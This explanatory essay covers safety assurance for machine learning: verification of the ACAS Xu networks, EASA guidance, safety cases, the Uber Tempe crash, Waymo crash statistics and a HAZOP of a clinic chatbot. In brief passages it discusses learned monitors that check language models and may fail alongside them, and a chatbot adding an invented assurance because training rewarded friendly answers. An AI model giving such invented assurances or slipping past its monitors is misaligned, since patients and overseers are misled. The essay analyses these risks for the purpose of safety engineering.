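The program that computes a neural network's output is short, and developers can trace and test it like any other. A single input will usually run every statement and both sides of the only branch that matters. The developer then has full coverage but has learned almost nothing about how the network behaves, because the same program would behave completely differently with different weights.

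If testers instead counted every unit as a branch, since each one is either on or off, even a small network of 300 units would have up to $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, which is too many to test. Tracing a requirement to specific weights doesn't work either, because no particular weight makes an aircraft turn away from traffic on its left, and most weights contribute to many different answers.

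Current certification relies on engineers who work from requirements, produce designs that other people can understand, and trace the code back to the functions it serves, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on the industry's draft standard for machine learning. Training replaces much of this with data. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that nobody can separate a model's behaviour from the data and the learning process behind it. Machine-learning developers also move repeatedly between data, training and testing, while aviation standards call for documents and approvals in a fixed order. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes this conflict as a recurring obstacle.

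### ACAS Xu: a network with an answer key

The best-known attempt to get round these problems concerned ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers had not written rules for each kind of encounter. They built a probabilistic model of how two aircraft move and computed the expected cost of each possible instruction $a$ in each situation $s$:

$$Q(s,a) = C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \min_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

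Here $C$ is the immediate penalty, which is very high for a near-collision and low for an unnecessary turn, and $P$ is the probability that the situation $s'$ comes next. A table stored the results. In flight, the system would look up its situation in the table and choose the instruction with the lowest penalty from five options: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn left or right.

The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft computers. In the mid-2010s Kyle Julian and colleagues at Stanford trained neural networks to imitate the table. The best-known version had 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous instruction and nine values of the time left before the aircraft lost vertical separation. Each network took five numbers as input (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and had 300 units in six layers. Each had about 13,300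 weights and constants, so the full set had about 600,000 and fit in under 3 megabytes.

*Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, introduced a solver for proving properties of these networks. If every unit is fixed as on or off, the network reduces to linear equations, which computers solve easily, but there are too many combinations to try them all. The solver searched for an input that would violate a stated property. It let units break the on-off rule temporarily, repaired them one by one, and split a unit into two cases only when the repairs kept failing. If it showed that no violating input existed, the property held for every input in the region, which testing could not establish.

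The solver proved that none of the 42 networks it tested ever rates "clear of conflict" as the best instruction when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching. These proofs took just under eight hours in total. Proving that one network gives "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far away took about 50 hours. The solver timed out on the property that a network should never order a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. It also found an input for which a network broke a rule about which instruction may follow a weak left turn.

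Within a year, Shiqi Wang and colleagues had a method that was about 200 times faster on average, and the ACAS Xu networks became a routine benchmark for verification tools. But the proofs still covered only selected regions and one instruction at a time, whereas a collision depends on a whole sequence of instructions and movements. They also assumed correct sensor readings and exact arithmetic, although real computers round. In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed with image classifiers that rounding errors can produce wrong answers that a verifier has supposedly ruled out.

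ACAS Xu was also an unusually easy subject for verification. Its inputs were a few physical quantities, so engineers could write "close ahead and approaching" as a set of inequalities, and the table supplied a reference answer for every situation it covered. Nobody can write "this picture contains a runway" as inequalities on pixels, so for image networks researchers mostly prove the weaker claim that small changes to a particular picture will not change the network's answer.

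The official ACAS Xu standard of 2020 kept the tables. A year later, Mathieu Damour and colleagues proposed a hybrid that would use networks where engineers could verify them against the table and parts of the table everywhere else. The design is sensible, but it depends on having a table to check the networks against.

### What regulators ask for instead

EASA set out its approach in a concept paper. The second issue, published in March 2024, covers AI that assists a person and AI that can act while a person oversees it and can override it. The paper's main replacement for tracing code to requirements is "learning assurance", which means planned, systematic work to show that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs well enough on data it was not trained on.

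This work begins with the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which an automated system should work. For a network that finds runways, these might include the distance and angle of approach, the height of the sun, the weather and the type of runway markings. EASA asks for one description for the whole system and a more detailed one for the part that contains the model. Developers use the detailed description to decide what data to collect. In service, the system can use it to detect when it has left the conditions it was trained for.

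EASA wants evidence that the domain contains no gaps. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA suggests dividing the domain into small boxes and checking the data and the model's stability in each. Six parameters with ten steps each give a million boxes, and twelve parameters give a trillion. Developers can discard impossible combinations, such as snow lying on a hot runway. But a complete set of boxes can still miss a condition that nobody listed, such as reflections from standing water, and Downer found the same problem in engine tests.

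Developers then follow a sequence that EASA draws as a W, because it adds a second descent and climb to the V-shaped diagram of ordinary development. They set requirements, prepare data, train the model, check what it has learned, install it on the aircraft's hardware and check it again there. They also have to put a limit on how much worse the model could do in use than in testing. In a simple version of such a limit, with $n$ independent test cases, the true error rate exceeds the measured one by no more than

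$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

except with probability $\delta$. For 100,000 test images and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is about 0.4 percentage points. This holds only if the images are independent and resemble those the aircraft will meet. A thousand frames from one landing are far from being a thousand independent cases.

Developers must choose most of the methods themselves. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools or processes for meeting them. EASA concedes that current technology may not be able to meet some of the objectives.

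The guidance therefore limits where developers may use learned models. At first, they may not use any at level A or B. Models trained on unlabelled data may be used no higher than level D. The guidance covers only models frozen by the time of approval, which excludes models that keep learning in flight.

The ban on levels A and B limits the damage a bad model could do and makes the reliability target practical to test. A catastrophic failure must not happen more than about once in a billion flight hours, but European guidance for large aeroplanes allows a major failure up to once in 100,000 hours. By the $3/n$ rule, 300,000 hours without a failure would support that rate, and a hundred units running day and night would accumulate those hours in about four months.

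The industry standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have drafted a standard called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It has the same level C ceiling for aircraft and covers only models that learned from labelled examples and no longer change. For some ground systems in air traffic control, the draft would allow one level higher than EASA's 2024 paper does.

SAE International and EUROCAE write in their slides that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This is hard to accept as it stands, because it describes reliability rather than safety. A runway finder that is wrong 1 per cent of the time may be tolerable if its errors are scattered, but dangerous if they all come at dusk. The draft partly guards against this by keeping the usual hazard assessment of the whole aircraft, in which engineers can set thresholds according to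 what each error would do, so the protection depends on how well they set them.

The FAA has made less progress towards rules. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. The agency favours starting with low-risk uses and relying on industry standards. It also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, because responsibility must stay with the people who design and operate it.

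By early December 2026, none of this work had produced finished rules. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA had not yet responded to comments on its first regulatory proposal, and that a second would adapt the general framework to particular parts of aviation. The first proposal covers learning from labelled and unlabelled data and leaves generative AI for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The joint standard has also been delayed. Its committee began in 2019, received about 1,800 comments in a first ballot in 2025, and aimed to publish in June 2026, but the working group's page on the EUROCAE site, *WG-114*, now gives the end of the year as the target.

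| Document | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guide developers of AI that assists or works with people | Published March 2024; not binding |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 03 | Add reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), symbolic AI and advanced automation | Proposed June 2026; consultation ended 12 August |
| EASA proposal NPA 2025-07 | Set general specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act | Published November 2025; Ryan reported responses still pending in September |
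| ARP6983/ED-324 | Give industry a development standard | Draft; EUROCAE is aiming for 31 December 2026 |
| FAA roadmap | Set out principles and plans | First version published in 2024; not binding |

### A simple monitor that can override the network

EASA accepts in its concept paper that developers may never explain a network fully and will have to deal with the remaining risk in other ways. One way is to surround the network with software that engineers can verify, such as a simple program that monitors the aircraft and takes control if the network is about to do something dangerous.

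Suppose a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using a camera. The hazard is that the aircraft crosses a stop line and enters an active runway. The monitor needs only the distance to the line $d$, the speed $v$, the reaction time $t$ and the braking rate $a$. It applies the brakes when

$$d \le vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A monitor that has to stop an aircraft before a line must act 35 metres ahead of it if the aircraft is moving at 10 metres per second, the reaction time is one second and the brakes slow it at 2 metres per second squared. Engineers can trace this rule to a requirement and test every branch of the code that implements it. SAE's general guidance on aircraft systems allows one of two independent parts in some designs to meet only level C if the other meets level A. Engineers could therefore pair a learned component with a verified monitor and use it in a function where it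 would otherwise not be allowed.

The monitor works because engineers can define the hazard with a few measurements and stopping is safe. An aircraft in flight may have no equivalent of stopping. The monitor also needs its own source of information, or one bad sensor will give both it and the network wrong data. And an override can be a hazard, as MCAS was on the 737 MAX.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites a review of the field that found no single method is enough at every level of criticality. Proofs, monitors and design restrictions each meet only some of the objectives, so developers have to combine them and explain why the combination is good enough.

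### Arguing that a system is safe

A document that gives such an explanation is called a safety case. It begins with a claim, for example that an aircraft will not enter an active runway without clearance. It then divides the claim into smaller ones (the monitor locates the line correctly, the brakes work, the network cannot disable the monitor) and supports each with tests, proofs or operating records. Under a standard like DO-178C, much of the reasoning is unstated because the drafters have already decided which activities are sufficient. A developer who cannot meet every requirement of the standard has to supply the missing reasoning.

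The practice developed in the British nuclear industry after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. It spread to the offshore oil industry after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended that operators be required to show that their platforms were safe, and regulations followed in 1992. In his 1998 doctoral thesis at the University of York, Tim Kelly developed a widely used way of drawing the arguments as diagrams.

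In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft with a safety case, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people aboard. Fuel had most probably leaked onto a hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that a careful safety case would have caught the danger. The contractor, BAE Systems, had left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open and more than 30 per cent unclassified. Haddon-Cave thought that those involved had treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed the Nimrod was safe after 30 years of flying. But the RAF had added air-to-air refuelling in the 1980s, which the original designers had not planned for, so part of the Nimrod's good record, like the 737 MAX's, came from an earlier design.

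In a 2011 paper on safety cases in regulation, Leveson argued that when a regulator asks people to show that a system is safe, they will look for evidence that it is and will usually find some. She recommended that they look instead for ways it could cause a loss.

Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod's was a bad one, and that Haddon-Cave wanted to reform the practice, not end it. He proposed shorter documents, written by people who know the aircraft, which he called "risk cases". Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby addressed the complaint about bias more directly in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They asked authors to record the strongest reasons for doubting each claim and then answer them. This is an improvement because a reviewer can see which doubts the authors considered. But it will not help much if the authors want the aircraft approved and the reviewer has no time, and having an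 independent adviser did not prevent the failures in the Nimrod's safety case.

### A model for any purpose

Britain's defence standard defines a safety case as showing that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". A general-purpose language model has neither a given application nor a given environment, since people ask it about medicines, contracts and computer code, in any language and for any reason. The National Academies committee observes that such a model's setting is defined only implicitly, by its training or test data, and is therefore hard to describe for safety purposes. A developer cannot divide everything a person might type into boxes and check each one.

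The more abstract alternatives to DO-178C have the same problem. Michael Holloway of NASA described one of them, the Overarching Properties, in 2019. It requires developers to show that they have defined the right behaviour, that the system behaves that way, and that anything else in the system does no unacceptable harm. A flight computer does little beyond its defined behaviour, but when an airline uses a language model to answer questions about its manuals, nearly everything the model can do falls outside that definition.

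A monitor is no easier to build, because there is no formula for identifying a dangerous answer as there is for calculating stopping distance. Developers therefore usually have to use a second learned model to check the first. This may catch many bad answers, but the second model needs its own assurance and may fail on the same inputs as the first.

One kind of safety case does not need a bounded domain. Joshua Clymer and colleagues described it in *Safety Cases* (2024) as an argument from inability. If a model cannot help cause a catastrophe even when testers try hard to make it do so, its developer need not list every setting in which it will be used. Some AI companies' safety frameworks rely on similar reasoning. The argument covers only the catastrophes that testers look for, and it no longer holds once a model becomes capable enough to help cause one. It also does not cover ordinary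 errors that any model can make, such as giving someone the wrong dose of a medicine.

Aviation's methods are much more useful when a developer uses a general model for one narrow job. One finalist in a 2026 EASA competition was a cockpit system that helps a crew compare options in an emergency but leaves the decision to the pilot. Its developers can specify the aircraft, the users and the information it may draw on, and then test it under those conditions. They would still have to show that a crew under pressure would notice bad advice.

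EASA's approach to AI tools in aviation organisations would transfer even more easily. A tool may need no approval if someone fully and independently checks everything it produces, but people who rely on its output unchecked should have evidence about the tool in proportion to the risk. Under this rule, a language model that writes flight software might not need approval. Nobody can trace the model's weights to a requirement, but engineers can trace the code it writes and test every branch, as they would if a person had written it.

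## Driverless cars: crash investigation and the counting of miles

A driverless car is more like an aircraft than any other product of machine learning is. It is a physical machine, its accidents happen at a particular time and place, and its operators can measure its use in miles. Two aviation practices, investigating serious accidents independently and comparing accident rates, therefore apply to it fairly easily. But a good accident rate can hide a dangerous weakness, as illustrated by the 2026 record of Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet.

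### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself, with a safety driver behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), states that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead.

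| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary and along the next lane by turns | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
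| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alarm and gentle slowing |

The software predicted an object's movement from its type and its earlier positions. Whenever it reclassified the object, it discarded the earlier positions. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each standing still or travelling along the next lane. The developers had also not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to watch for them.

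When the software did recognise an emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had chosen this delay because the software raised false alarms, and unnecessary hard braking is also dangerous. The delay applied whenever avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than a set limit. It gave the software time to check the hazard and the driver time to act, but no alarm sounded when it began. After that second, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow gently, even if harder braking would have made the impact less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

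By rough arithmetic from the NTSB's figures, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the one-second delay began. Without the delay, but with the same limit on how fast braking could build up, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. With the limit four times higher, as Uber set it after the crash, it would have hit her at a little over 20 mph. Better prediction would have helped more. When Uber simulated the crash with later software that kept each object's history and expected people to cross anywhere, the car began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided her.

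Uber had also removed two safeguards. It switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking during self-driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had a stake in the result, and its simulations assumed perfect sensors, but a British testing organisation, Thatcham Research, got broadly similar results on a track with a dummy. The other safeguard was a second employee in the car. Uber had ended that practice about five months before the crash, after a new tablet made it easier to log unusual events.

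### How the NTSB investigates

The NTSB, which dates from 1967, investigates transport accidents but does not regulate transport. The president appoints its five members and the Senate confirms them (NTSB announcement, 2026). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates cars. This separation lets the board criticise NHTSA more freely, because it is not judging its own decisions about whether and how to regulate. In the Tempe case, the board called NHTSA's process for assessing self-driving systems inadequate.

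The board makes organisations with relevant knowledge "parties" to an investigation. They contribute data and technical staff, but the board writes the conclusions. At Tempe the parties were Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transport department. The investigators needed Uber because only its engineers could explain how the software classified objects and replay what the sensors had recorded. The investigators checked what they could independently, for example by comparing the speeds in Uber's data with those in Volvo's separate recorders.

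Investigators also found that the car's dashboard video was misleading. In it, Herzberg emerges from darkness about two seconds before impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. When they returned to the road with police at the same hour, an officer driving the car could see a stand-in for Herzberg from about 194 metres away. This was a best case, because the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for. Still, the board concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

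The NTSB does not assign legal blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to withhold information. But the board does name a probable cause, which in the Tempe crash was the driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager despite having no experience in safety management. The board also listed Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing causes.

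The NTSB addressed all six of its recommendations to organisations. It asked NHTSA to make developers submit safety assessments before testing on public roads, and to evaluate those assessments. The NTSB's covering letter (2019) asked for a response within 90 days, and NHTSA (2020) replied in time, but NTSB recommendations are not legally binding, so NHTSA was free to decline. Uber changed more quickly. It put two people back in each car, installed cameras that alert a driver who looks away, kept Volvo's braking system on and cut its top testing speed from 45 mph to 25. Researchers have since proposed a board like the NTSB for AI.

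### The safety driver

Prosecutors were not bound by the board's approach. In 2019 the county attorney reviewing the case found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, but the following year prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and received three years of supervised probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for outcomes like this. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure, despite having had little control over it, and this protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Car makers benefited from a similar shifting of blame long before automation. Kroll and colleagues recall that in 1965 Ralph Nader attacked the industry for blaming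 crashes on reckless individual drivers.

The driver at Tempe had more control than Elish's term implies. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, against company rules, and she looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked up about a second before impact, and could probably have stopped the car if she had been watching the road. But Uber had designed a system that relied on the driver alone to stop the car at the critical moment, and had then assigned one person to watch it for hours. Both were at fault, but prosecutors charged only the driver.

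Uber also had good reason to expect inattention. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask people to monitor the automation, which people do badly. Experiments had shown that even a motivated person cannot keep watching for a rare event for much more than half an hour. People who seldom do a task by hand also lose the skill they need when they suddenly have to take over.

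According to the NTSB, other research found that people are worse at detecting failures when a system fails less often. The Tempe driver had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. Confidence built up over earlier trips explains her behaviour better than tiredness during the trip that ended in the crash, because she had put the phone in place before setting off and took her longest look away, 26.5 seconds, on the first lap. She was not unusual, as Uber caught 18 safety drivers breaking its phone rule in the 11 months to February 2018, even though managers seldom checked the videos.

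The middle stage of development is awkward because the human backup gets worse as the car improves, but the company has to rely on that backup until the car is good enough to drive alone. To decide when it is good enough, the company needs evidence about how often the car crashes.

### 275 million miles

In 2016 two researchers at the RAND Corporation worked out how much driving that evidence would take. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, started from the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Suppose a driverless car is exactly that dangerous, so that its chance of causing a death in any one mile is $p = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$. The $3/n$ bound from aviation, solved for $n$, gives the distance after which a clean record would show with 95 per cent confidence that the car is no worse than human drivers:

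$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{2.996}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover the distance.

Driverless Future, a website about self-driving cars, objected that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. Counting crashes raises RAND's figure to 291 million miles, which hardly changes the conclusion.

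Requiring no deaths at all is a bigger difficulty. A car as dangerous as human drivers would cause three deaths on average in 275 million miles, and a car twice as safe would cause one and a half. The safer car's chance of causing no deaths is $e^{-1.5}$, or about 22 per cent, so it would fail the test nearly four times out of five. Even a car ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time.

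Testers could instead estimate the death rate from the deaths that occur, but this takes far more driving. If deaths are independent, the relative margin of error on a rate estimated from $k$ deaths is roughly $1.96/\sqrt{k}$ at 95 per cent confidence. A 20 per cent margin requires about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the death rate of human drivers.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate that driverless cars were safe before they went on sale. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 contribution to a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that their calculation ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. It argues that nobody would build a driverless car without taking precautions, so the more realistic question is how much the miles add to the confidence those precautions justify. It still considers the simple calculation useful for exposing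 claims based on far too little driving.

Developers can also count injuries, which are more common than deaths. Americans suffered about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so the same calculation gives about 3.9 million miles, which a large fleet can drive in weeks.

### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost exactly RAND's figure. This does not settle RAND's question. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries and says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths alone.

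The evidence on injuries is strong. Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, regardless of who was at fault. This is a reduction of 82 per cent, or about 840 fewer crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo's cars also had 95 per cent fewer crashes per mile that caused serious injury or death, and 93 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians.

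Waymo made these calculations itself, but outsiders can check them. NHTSA has required developers to report crashes since 2021, and Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes it counted. Its researchers have also described the method in peer-reviewed papers, most recently Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, which covered 56.7 million miles.

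The result depends heavily on which human drivers Waymo chose for the comparison. It used police records for passenger vehicles in the same counties, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raised the human injury figure by nearly half, because an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. This correction is reasonable but uncertain, and without it the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo's method applies no such correction to crashes in which an airbag went off, and these were also 82 per cent less frequent.

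Human injury crash rates vary much more from area to area than Waymo's. Waymo had 0.52 to 0.86 injury crashes per million miles across its five areas, while human drivers had 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is therefore 90 per cent in San Francisco but only 65 per cent in Los Angeles, and a single national percentage would mean little in a city with different roads.

The human drivers in the comparison include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and people in old cars. The age of the cars seems to matter little. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models. Nobody has good figures for how far sober, attentive people drive, so Waymo can't be compared with them in the same way. For a city deciding whether to allow the service,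 the average driver is a sensible standard, because average drivers are already on its roads. Someone choosing between a Waymo and a lift from a careful friend should expect a smaller difference than 82 per cent.

### What the average leaves out

In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in several cities to improve how its cars responded to construction zones. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). A recall of such cars usually means a software update.

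ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction zone on Highway 101, near San Francisco. Another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in early November. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped using freeways in its other markets too.

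Later that month the company issued two more recalls, one for entering closed freeway lanes and one for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. They covered all 4,488 of its cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One of the recalls still had no fix at the end of November.

None of this affects the 82 per cent figure. Waymo pointed out that the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not be included in a count of injury crashes. They also happened on freeways, which the comparison leaves out because Waymo has driven too few miles there. Its record on city streets is little evidence of its safety on freeways.

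The average could hide even injuries. If Waymo's cars had injured people in ten more crashes at construction sites on city streets, the reduction in injury crashes would have fallen from 82 per cent to 81. Road workers would bear all of the added risk, which would be large for them but small for the public as a whole.

Shared software makes the problem worse. When a human driver misreads a row of cones, the next driver will probably read it correctly. But every Waymo car runs much the same program, so a closure that confuses one is likely to confuse others. This is called common-cause failure, and three cars entering the same closure is an example. An accident rate calculated over millions of separate miles does not show whether the next accident would involve one car or several.

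The regulator was right to act before anyone was hurt. Cars driving among road workers are a hazard, and whether a worker dies depends partly on where people happen to be standing. Waymo had already tried and failed to correct this hazard, which is stronger evidence of danger than a first mistake would have been. The ban was also narrow, since the cars could keep running on city streets, where their record is good.

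### Why cars suit both methods

The Tempe investigation worked partly because the accident was obvious and nobody disputed that a death was a loss. The car had also recorded its sensor data, its classifications and the driver's face. The driver told investigators that she had been using the company's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log showed that she had not. An independent board already had the legal power to investigate highway crashes.

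Counting miles works because a mile driven by a driverless car is roughly comparable to a mile driven by a person on the same street, and states have recorded human crashes for decades. There is no similar record of how often people give each other bad medical advice, so there is no obvious human rate to compare with a chatbot's error rate.

Cars also have a fairly clear operational design domain. Uber's software engaged only on routes the company had mapped, and Uber limited testing to 45 mph and ruled out heavy rain and snow. These limits make it possible to say which conditions a safety record covers. They did not protect Herzberg, who was crossing a mapped road in dry weather, because they did not address pedestrians away from crosswalks.

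Cars meet the condition of design stability least well. Waymo's 271 million miles combine many software versions, and the company says it approves each new one through a safety case rather than by the average crash rate. A new version as dangerous as human drivers would be in nearly four injury crashes in its first million miles, compared with Waymo's average of fewer than one. The fleet drives millions of miles a week, so the company could expect to notice within a week or two. A version that was worse only at closed freeway ramps, or only in rare fatal crashes, could run much longer before the figures changed.

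## Chemical plants and chat systems: deviations and layers of protection

Waymo can judge its cars by counting crashes because most crashes are survivable and the cars have driven many miles. A chemical company can't measure a plant's safety this way because one release of poison gas may kill thousands of people. Its engineers instead search the design for hazards before the plant runs, then add safeguards until they calculate that an accident is unlikely enough. The hazard search also works on a chat system with one narrow job. The calculation works much less well for chat systems because it needs safeguards that fail independently, and language models tend to make the same mistakes.

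### How a HAZOP works

The British firm Imperial Chemical Industries developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in the 1960s. According to *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026), the method assumes that hazards arise when a process departs from the conditions its designers intended.

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, 2022) describes four steps. First, the organisation sets the scope and picks a team that knows the plant's design, operation and maintenance. Second, the team divides the plant into parts. Third, for each part, it combines guide words with properties such as flow, temperature and pressure to produce possible deviations. Fourth, it records what could cause each deviation, what harm would follow and what would prevent it.

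Common guide words are "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "as well as", "part of", "other than", "early" and "late". For a pipe that carries cooling water to a reactor, "no flow" might come from a stopped pump or a valve left shut, and the reactor would overheat. "Reverse flow" could carry chemicals from the reactor back into the water supply, which few people would think of unprompted. A team that applied "as well as" to the storage tank at Bhopal would consider water mixing with the methyl isocyanate, which is what caused the disaster.

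Unlike FMEA, which starts from a part that fails, a HAZOP starts from the state of the process, so it can also find hazards that arise when every part is working.

### Four deviations in a clinic's chat system

Suppose a clinic gives its patients a chat system built on a language model. The system should answer questions about the medicines a patient has been prescribed, repeat the prescribed dose, and send anyone with danger signs to a doctor. A doctor, a pharmacist, a nurse, a patient and an engineer go through the design together. Four of their deviations might look like this:

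| Guide word | In a pipe | In the chat system | Possible cause | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More | Too much flow | The answer gives a higher dose than the prescription | A parent asks about a child, and the model answers for an adult | Ordinary software compares every dose with the prescription |
| No | No flow | A patient mentions danger signs, and the answer does not advise seeking help | The signs come up in passing, in a question about something else | A separate check looks for danger signs in every message |
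| Reverse | Flow runs backwards | The answer tells the patient to keep taking a medicine that the surgeon said to stop | The question assumes that carrying on is right, and the model goes along with it | The system quotes the surgeon's instruction word for word |
| As well as | An impurity in the fluid | The dose is right, but the answer adds an invented assurance about alcohol | Training rewarded full and friendly answers | For interactions, the system shows only text that a pharmacist has approved |

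Even this small exercise is useful. An answer that leaves out the advice to see a doctor may contain no false statement, so a grader who checks facts would pass it. The surgeon's instruction shows that the system needs access to the patient's discharge letter, which the engineer may not have planned for.

However, the "as well as" row can never be complete, because a language model can add a sentence about anything. A chemical plant holds a limited number of substances, so chemists can list the impurities that might get into a pipe.

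HAZOP also relies heavily on the people who carry it out. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns that there is no systematic way to adapt the guide words to a new field, and that the results become questionable when the boundary of the study is vast or poorly defined. The boundary problem is worse for a general-purpose chatbot, which has hardly any boundary, than for a clinic's medicine service, which has a reasonably clear one.

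### New meanings for old guide words

Most published adaptations concern machines with a definite task. Qi and colleagues studied an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and a neural network to find and enter a dock. They applied guide words to the whole vehicle, the process of training the network, and the network's internal layers. For the vehicle, "no action" meant drifting in the current, perhaps because the camera had stopped sending data. One remedy was a second guidance system using sound. For training, "less" meant too little data instead of too little water. Analysing the training process led them to causes that an inspection of the finished vehicle would miss, such as people mislabelling pictures.

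Hazard analysis needs other changes for robots that work close to people. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) extends a guide word for data with the wrong value to physical actions, such as a robot using too much force. *EHAZOP* (2024) looks for ethical hazards in an assistive robot by asking what would happen if it acted earlier than the user expected, or with less autonomy.

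*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) applies HAZOP to the people who decide whether an advanced AI system is safe. They spend 90 minutes, without AI help, using six guide words ("no", "partial", "wrong level", "deferred", "assumed" and "as-if") to find unrecorded reasons for doubt. This tests whether they understand the system, which is normally assumed in a HAZOP.

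Case studies like these can show that guide words help analysts identify plausible hazards. It would take years of use to establish whether they also prevent accidents, and the newer variants have not been used for that long.

### The Codex analysis

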